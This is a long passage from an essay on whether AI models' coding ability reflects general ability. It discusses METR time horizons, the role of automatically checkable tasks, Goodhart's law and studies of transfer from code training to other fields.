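Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that could have produced the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. The abilities still improve together, because developers pay for progress on all of them at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

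Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not coding skill carries over to other tasks. The history of AI has examples of both narrow and transferable skill. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialized systems at many language tasks.

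A middle position comes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who, as Krakauer recounts, argued in 1916 that a general factor can arise when different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Fixing a bug and answering a question about a contract both require a model to read a long text and notice an exception in it. Better reading would raise both scores, even if the model had no single ability behind all its skills. Coding would then be a good proxy only for work that shares many of these small abilities.

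Epoch AI takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became exceptional at advanced mathematics only later, presumably after it invested in that too. Developers also spend large sums on training data for particular industries. This may be stronger evidence, because they would have little reason to buy such data in a purely deep world. But a developer might buy it for a small advantage in a valuable market even if its models learn most of what they need from other fields.

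Epoch AI says a better test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark for an unusual task, one that no model has been trained on, follow the general factor. A close match would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what companies have put in their training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly may also attract more attention, which would make such exceptions look more common than they are.

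Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of picture puzzles that involve working out the pattern in a grid and choosing the missing piece. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. GPT-5 solved only about 28% of the puzzles, while people in an earlier study solved 81%. When the researchers combined the puzzles with their other tests, which included many text versions, the correlation with the standard benchmarks rose to 0.86. Ten models are too few to settle much, and the low scores may mainly reflect trouble reading the images. Still, the results show that a general factor drawn almost entirely from text can easily miss abilities that text doesn't test.

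Most of the models in these studies come from companies that try to make them good at everything. Their scores can show that coding and general ability go together when companies do this, but not what would happen if a company put nearly all its effort into code. Epoch AI also includes a model in its index only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks, and notes that a highly specialized model may get a low value even if it is excellent in its own field.

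Such a company would be the first to find out whether the link between coding and general ability is deep or contingent. If it is deep, the company's models would improve at law and medicine without any special work. If it is contingent, they would improve only at coding, and their coding scores would overstate their general ability. To find out without waiting for the market, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without code and compare them on other tasks.

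## Is software a typical field or an unusually easy one for AI?

Coding scores could rank AI models correctly for every kind of work and still be a poor guide to what the models can do outside software. Suppose every model could manage a week of programming but only ten minutes of office work. The best programmers among them might also be the best office workers, so the correlation would be high even though no model could be left alone to do a week of office work. To find out whether software is a typical field, researchers have to compare models' progress in different fields on a common scale.

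### Human working time as a common scale

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at such a scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and recorded which of the tasks each model could do. Models did worse on the tasks that took people longer, and METR describes the decline with this formula:

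odds of success = exp(*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*))

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is 0 and the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time.

A model might have a horizon of 100 minutes and a *β* of 0.6, roughly the average for METR's own tasks. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so its odds of success are exp(−1.2), or 0.30, which is a 23% chance (0.30/1.30). A 25-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the chance is 77%.

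For the model to succeed 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon. That is 20 minutes, a fifth of the headline figure. At 99% reliability, the formula gives about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

A horizon of 100 minutes refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. The people METR timed came to each task without any background, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the project might have needed far less time, so a 100-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for that long.

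The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 26 models' results on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for the models than two-minute ones. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

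*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the measure of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving in a field than of exactly how capable it is there now.

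### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put nine existing benchmarks on this scale in July 2025. Software tasks were not an outlier in a group that also included programming contests, mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions. All four had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months.

Software was far ahead of computer use, where an agent operates a desktop or a website as a person would. Time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at one doubling every four months. The agents may have had more trouble operating the computer than deciding what to do. On OSWorld, a test of simple desktop jobs, more than 75% of the sampled failures involved wrong mouse clicks, often after a sound plan. Epoch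 AI noted in 2025 that the best system completed 42.5% of these jobs, while people completed about 73% and typically took under two minutes.

Self-driving cars were improving much more slowly. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, and found that the horizon of Tesla's system grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year (0.6 doublings), compared with 8 for a field whose horizon doubles every four months. METR suspected that Waymo was well ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

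In some cases the scale didn't work. The length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Chess tasks give absurdly long horizons. According to a calculation that Epoch AI quotes, a researcher who used them in the early 1990s would have credited computers with horizons of hours or days.

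The comparison is rough. For several benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed a *β* of 0.6 and calculated the horizon from that and the score. Many of the human times were estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, the times came from a METR researcher who attempted 28 of them and got 24 right. METR also points out that most of the benchmarks came from areas where AI is relatively good. The benchmarks almost entirely omit the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

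### What has happened since

Software horizons have become so long that METR has struggled to measure them. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of test tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period through February, already calls the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning that few tasks were left that the best models couldn't do.

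In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result for the next record holder, when only 5 of the 228 tasks were long enough to be useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information for the latest figure.

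| Model | Estimated 50% horizon on software tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | About a working week | – |

Measurements from METR's January tasks were unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to Faisal, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, equivalent to a tenfold increase each year.

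The same update included open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result is expressed as a time horizon, so we can't tell whether models are two years behind on judgement tasks compared with software, as they were on computer use in 2025, or ten years behind.

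Results are similar for office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capability. That standard is high, though, and a model that fell just short of it could still save people a lot of time.

A low score on a broad test isn't enough to show that AI is better at software than at other fields. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, on which the best model scores 12%. But software engineering is one of the 11, and the researchers set out to make every field hard for the best models.

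### A gap inside software too

Agents also do much worse at ordinary technical work than METR's horizons would suggest. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents complete tasks in its own research without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human effort | March | October |
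|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives rough horizons from these percentages. If the typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but 2.2 hours is only about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week. By the same estimate, the 80% horizon in October was about 15 minutes.

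*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, using models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

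Some of this gap may come from the method. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a job that takes one of them two hours might take METR's outsiders a day. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could finish alone, for instance because a colleague has to make a decision first. If more than 20% of tasks were like that, even a perfect agent would fall short of 80% reliability at every task length, so its 80% horizon would be zero. But such errors would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

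Success also varied by type of task. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A programmer might have expected the opposite, since the second type is mostly coding.

Even a capable agent may lack information that the person it works for takes for granted. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why AI could do hour-long software tasks but hadn't taken over writing emails, most of which take a person less than an hour. To answer a message about a job, the agent has to know whether its user wants the job and when they are free. METR's tasks come with all the necessary information and a clear standard of success. Many programming jobs, such as the request for weekly meetings, are closer to answering that message than to METR's tasks.

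### Why software may run ahead

Software has several advantages as a field for training AI. Developers can check a model's attempt in seconds by running tests. The model can fail thousands of times and start again from an identical copy of the project, which isn't possible with a patient or a negotiation. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with tests and records of how they fixed bugs. AI companies also invest heavily in coding because they can sell the resulting tools to programmers and use them in their own work.

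Automatic checks help after training too. If a model has a 23% chance of success on a 400-minute task, it can try eight times and keep any attempt that passes the tests. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third, so it could raise success from about half to about two-thirds. Without an automatic check, a person would have to read all eight attempts to find the good one.

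In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", that the easier a task's result is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. If he is right, software tasks are easy for AI to the extent that their results are easy to verify, and the same is true of tasks in other fields. All the fields in METR's leading group in 2025 had tasks with definite answers that a program could check.

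The timing of recent progress offers some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use external tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools, although Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure.

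Horizons on METR's tasks also grew faster as companies spent more on reinforcement learning. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Horizons were still shorter than some people had expected, as ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that they would reach eight hours by then. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the faster trend to this growth in spending and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of all computing costs. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

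The checkability argument also weakens METR's comparison of fields. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. A benchmark for law or science therefore tends to cover the most checkable part of that field, as do most of the tests used to identify the general factor. Coding scores may predict scores on science questions so well partly because both kinds of test have checkable answers.

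### Mathematics as a second checkable field

If checking is what matters, AI should have made comparable progress in mathematics, and it has. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

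In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

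People who see software as a route to general intelligence can cite these results as evidence. The companies whose models had become excellent programmers soon had models that could settle famous problems in mathematics. Long proofs and large programs both require planning, exactness and keeping track of what depends on what, so the same ability may well serve both.

The results fit the checkability view equally well. A proof checker does for a mathematician what a test suite does for a programmer, but more reliably, because it covers every case. Lean is a programming language, so a model that writes a Lean proof is writing code that the computer either accepts or rejects. Mathematics is too similar to software to show which view is right. The manuscripts without checking code also fit the checkability view, because a model could have learned to write such proofs by practising on problems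 whose answers its trainers could check.

Skill at mathematics and skill at software are not identical, however. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses Epoch AI's index to compare two leading models from earlier in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. This is slight evidence that companies can develop one skill ahead of the other, though both models are very strong at both.

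A comparable advance in a field where results are hard to check would be much better evidence for general ability. For example, a model might propose a new explanation of a historical event that specialists come to prefer after years of argument. METR's judgement tasks are a modest step towards this kind of test, and the results so far support the checkability view.

### When the proxy becomes the target

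Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim for it. A school that trains its pupils only for the exam may raise their marks without teaching them much else. Coding scores are especially open to this problem because AI companies train on coding as well as measuring themselves by it. Poolside chose coding as a target because it considers coding a good proxy for general intelligence.

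*How to game the METR plot* applies the objection to time horizons. In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The task descriptions were public, and most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A company could collect similar tasks and train on them. It wouldn't need to have METR in mind, because AI companies want to improve these skills anyway. OpenAI had said publicly that it was working on them for its Codex coding models.

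Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon may have been low partly because of a training choice. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, so its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. Those six tasks were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model for such contests because the skill is dangerous.

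Small differences in score can also produce large differences in horizon. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. Solving a few extra tasks, whether through skill or through practice on similar ones, could therefore greatly increase a model's reported horizon.

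The critic also suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied with a different curve that gave the same trend, and the critic largely accepted this. They agreed that the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities is the more serious concern. The rise in horizons is real for the kinds of task that METR uses, but the overlap casts doubt on whether horizons in other fields also rose.

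According to Epoch AI, some researchers once thought that solving chess would be highly relevant to building AGI and considered it a good proxy to aim for. In people, chess skill correlates with some other abilities. But engineers built machines just for chess, and by 1997 a computer could beat the world champion without being able to do anything else. Epoch AI asks whether the current focus on self-contained software tasks is the same mistake.

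Today's coding models can do much more than a chess computer, so using coding as a proxy for general intelligence can't be quite the same mistake as using chess. Goodhart's law is also less of a problem if training models to code improves their general ability, because a company that aims at coding scores will then raise both.

### Can developers make other fields checkable?

Developers can answer the charge that software is a special case by building checkable tasks for other fields. A lawyer could take a 60-page lease, insert three clauses that contradict each other, and have a program check whether a model finds them. For work without a single right answer, such as a letter of advice, an expert could write marking criteria and a language model could apply them, as in FrontierCode. Kan and colleagues' benchmark shows that people are already writing demanding tasks for law, finance and biology.

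This is slow and expensive. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. By contrast, a developer can take a ready-made programming task, with its tests, from a project's public history. The checks also cover only what the expert thought of. For example, a model could find all three planted clauses but miss that the tenant can't afford the rent.

Language models also have to be good judges if developers want to use them as graders. In METR's philosophy task, models scored arguments less well than people did, and graders with that weakness would reward the wrong arguments in training. Models may improve, but it is hardest to tell whether an automatic judge is any good in the subjects where developers most need one.

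Even an excellent judge would have to wait for the results of some work before evaluating it. A manager who hires one of two candidates may learn in a year whether the choice was good, but will never learn how the other would have done. An AI developer could train a model on a simulation of the office and the candidates, but the model would then learn how the simulation behaves, which may differ from a real office.

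The reply may still succeed for a large part of paid work, since accounts have to balance and many legal questions have settled answers. But if every field needs its own tasks, experts and checks, only the training method carries over from software, and a legal model could get its skill almost entirely from legal exercises. For Poolside's argument to hold, practice on code would itself have to make the model better at reading the lease, before any lawyer had planted a contradiction in it to create a training exercise.

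## Does training on code improve other abilities?

Researchers have compared models trained with and without code during both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

### Code in pretraining

In the early 2020s, models trained on a lot of code were often good at reasoning too. This didn't show that the code was responsible, because the models differed in many other ways. Ma and colleagues tried to settle the question by comparing a model pretrained on text and code with similar models pretrained on text alone. The model with code did better at logical, legal, analogical and scientific reasoning. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that it was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens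 (words or fragments of words) compared with about 26.5 billion for the others. The extra data could have caused the improvement even if it hadn't been code.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen controlled for this by training many small models, each with about 374 million parameters, in two set-ups. In the first, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from zero to 90%, so more code meant less ordinary text. In the second, they trained every model on the same 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and gave some models up to 132 billion tokens of code as well. Control models got extra text instead of the extra code.

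Code helped most when the answer had a strict structure. One task was to turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula that marks who did what to which object. On sentences with unfamiliar grammatical combinations, the trend line rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the first set-up, and by 16.5 in the second. Code made almost no difference to whether the models closed their brackets, so that alone doesn't explain the gain. Arithmetic with long numbers also improved, although in the first set-up the benefit peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data.

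Models trained on more code were worse at turning sentences into the passive, at general knowledge (such as how many legs a horse has) and at working out what a speaker implies. This was true even in the second set-up, where all the models were trained on the same amount of ordinary text. In the first set-up, across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, code significantly increased the spread of the effects and raised the upper end, but it didn't significantly change the average.

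In the same year, Aryabumi and colleagues studied models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters and also found that more code reduced knowledge of the world. They reported weaker performance on ordinary-language tasks once code exceeded a quarter of the data. Neither study supports the idea that training on code makes a model better at everything. The models in both studies were hundreds of times smaller than the largest open models of 2026, so the best share of code may be quite different today.

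### Learning from real repairs

Reinforcement learning is closer to practising programming than to reading finished code. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model real bug reports with the relevant files and asked it to write repairs. They scored the repairs without running any tests. A repair in the wrong format scored −1, and any other scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text resembled the repair that the project's maintainers had merged.

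For comparison, they gave another copy supervised training, in which a model imitates written solutions. The solutions were based on the same collection of repairs, and the researchers mixed in general programming and conversation data. They then tested all three versions on other tasks:

| Test | Original model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
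| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

Most of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics came from the format of the answers rather than from better reasoning. The strict test required a particular word before the answer, and only the version trained with reinforcement learning used it consistently. When Wei and colleagues also accepted answers in a box, a common way of marking the result in mathematics, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, and the 9.2-point loss from supervised training became a gain of 0.8.

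The coding practice may well have taught the model to follow instructions about format, which is a useful skill. The original model wrote repairs in the required format only 12.2% of the time, while the trained model, which was penalized for every lapse during training, did so 95.6% of the time. But a model can get better at following a format without getting better at the subject being tested. On the exam questions, the gain was a third of a point. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model acquired general reasoning skills, but the lenient scores support only a small improvement outside code.

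### The same practice can help one model and hurt another

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that the effect of training on code depended on the starting model. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,000 programming problems, using a program to reward correct solutions. The base version had only been through pretraining, while the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions.

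| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 56.4% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic (CountDown) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 17.9% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Logic-grid puzzles (Zebra) | 0.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

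The instruct version improved on four of the five tests and the base version on only one. Some of the differences are tiny. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, each version's score changed by one question.

Answer format also affects these scores. According to Li and colleagues, the rigid structure of the coding data made the base model's answers to other questions inconsistent in form, so the marking program often couldn't find them. Format may also explain the jump from 0.3% to 31.2% on the logic grids. That jump brought the base model almost exactly level with the untrained instruct version, and training on mathematics also raised its score, to about 21%. The base model could probably solve many of these puzzles already but didn't present its solutions properly.

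Training the base version on code lowered its MATH500 score, while training it on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised the score from 56.4% to 68.4%. Training the instruct version on mathematics lowered its average on two coding tests from 72.9% to 65.8%. If code and mathematics used one common ability that any training would strengthen, training on one should not have lowered scores on the other. However, these short training runs may have changed how the models wrote their answers more than how well they could reason.

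### Law, finance and medicine

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also tested abilities less closely related to code. They compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with their versions before that training, using 16 benchmarks for code, mathematics and subjects that depend on knowledge. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in others.

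The gains behind these averages varied widely between models. Models given reinforcement learning only on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics, more than they gained in code, but much of this probably comes from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Before this training, it solved 0.5% of a set of simple Python tasks and 11.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Afterwards, it solved 76.8% and 80.1%. The model was built for programming, so its initial Python score was almost certainly low because it failed to answer in the expected form.

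Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test as well. They trained copies of one small model, with 1.5 billion adjustable values, on 40,000 problems each. One copy practised only on code, one only on mathematics, and one only on questions that require knowledge. These are some of the results for the code-trained copy:

| Field | Test | Before | After practice on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | BigCodeBench | 11.2% | 25.3% |
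| Code | MBPP | 47.4% | 54.0% |
| Code | HumanEval | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| Law | LegalBench | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| Finance | FinBench | 52.0% | 47.2% |
| Medicine | PubMedQA | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| Medicine | MedQA | 26.1% | 22.2% |

Training on code improved the model's overall coding score, though not its score on every coding test. It did not improve the overall mathematics score, and it lowered the overall score on knowledge questions by a statistically significant amount, despite a rise on one of the medical tests. The copy trained on mathematics did improve at code, so the benefit ran mainly from mathematics to code.

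To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 questions and a second model label each step, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between fields, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. Questions about law or medicine require more explanation of the background and less planning. If practice helps most with work that has a similar mix of steps, training on code prepares a model poorly for such questions.

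But code may not be the only cause, because the third copy also got worse at knowledge questions overall after training on 40,000 of them. Its finance score fell from 52.0% to 41.4%, a larger drop than the code-trained copy's. A model this small may contain too little information about finance, and rewarding right answers can't add facts that never appear in its output. The experiment is good evidence that training on code didn't improve the model's performance in law, finance or medicine, but it doesn't show that training on those subjects would have worked better.

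### A thousand repositories and 700 terminals

These tests all use fairly short questions, but Warner and Kant's argument is about long jobs, so studies of agents are more relevant to it. The most detailed ones come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of expert-written tasks can improve a model broadly.

In October, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, described training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion adjustable values, on 1,700 of the company's coding tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to make a specific change to a real software project. In the other 700, it had to produce something in a working computer environment, such as a file with particular contents. The reward for each attempt was:

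reward = *K* × (new requirements' checks passed / all such checks)

*K* is 1 if every test of the program's existing behaviour still passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes 3 of 12 new checks without breaking anything scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 things that used to work scores 0. The second kind of task has no tests of existing behaviour, so *K* is always 1.

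The fraction matters because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If the model makes eight attempts at a task, each with a 10% chance of complete success, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). At a 5% chance, all eight fail 66% of the time. If only complete success is rewarded, the model learns nothing from these groups, but partial credit lets it learn from the better failed attempts.

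The trained model improved on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, a test of building complete systems over many hours, means the model solved five tasks instead of one. But the combined improvement across benchmarks is very unlikely to be luck, and it remains statistically significant on the benchmarks released after Surge AI collected its tasks. The model also improved in two harnesses it never used in training.

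Mehta and colleagues then read pairs of attempts at the same task to find out what had changed. The original model usually came close. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. In one task with 20 listed requirements, it built nearly everything correctly but failed 16 of 137 checks because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them in the right place, which was specified in the eighteenth requirement.

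In another task, the agent had to make default values work in both named and unnamed functions. The original model handled only unnamed functions and tested only those, so its tests passed. The trained model took its first test from the example in the request. A different task was to make web pages load more smoothly without losing any visible elements. The original model deleted two components, while the trained model started by listing what it had to preserve.

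Fourth, training changed how the model checked its work when it had nothing to compare it with. When asked to write a program that unpacks compressed files, on a computer with no such files and no program to make them, the trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could compress a file, unpack it and see whether it got the original back. None of the 1,700 training tasks involved compression. The model also worked faster, and its median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98.

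This is strong evidence that practice on some coding tasks improves performance on others. It is less certain that habits explain the improvement, because Mehta and colleagues took their examples from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, where it was bound to look more careful than its predecessor. They also tested only coding and other work at a computer terminal. A model that rereads a list of 20 software requirements might reread a contract in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

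### From office work to code

Training did carry over from one field to another in an earlier Surge AI study, but from office work to coding, the opposite of the direction Poolside needs. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long office tasks involving things like spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches. None was a software-engineering task. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

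After training, the way the model worked on SWE-Bench Pro changed more than its score did. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. Its average repair added 112 lines of code, down from 416, and it spent a smaller share of its effort rereading. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) gives matching examples from office work and coding. In an office task, the original model correctly noted that a student could take only second-year courses, but later added a first-year course while fixing an overloaded timetable. In a coding task, it wrote a correct feature and then undid it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model kept to the requirement both times.

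Ritchie and colleagues found 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the trained model solved and the original model did not. The net gain was about 42 of the 731 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If the model did learn new habits, they improved its results overall but not on every task.

It is hard to say what caused the gain. Some of the office tasks involved typing commands in a terminal, which coding agents also do. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and the researchers didn't test the two stages separately. Kimi K2.6 had very probably had a lot of training on coding, so some of the careful habits in its office work may have come from that training. The reward also gave unsuccessful attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, which could have taught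 the model mainly to keep trying.

Even if models did learn the habits from office work, that would only partly support Poolside's case. It would show that long jobs in different fields have something in common, which Warner and Kant's argument requires, but it would also suggest that software is not especially useful for teaching it.

### Practice that doesn't travel far

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much weaker transfer. They trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a simple grid world. None involved programming, so the study is about agents in general.

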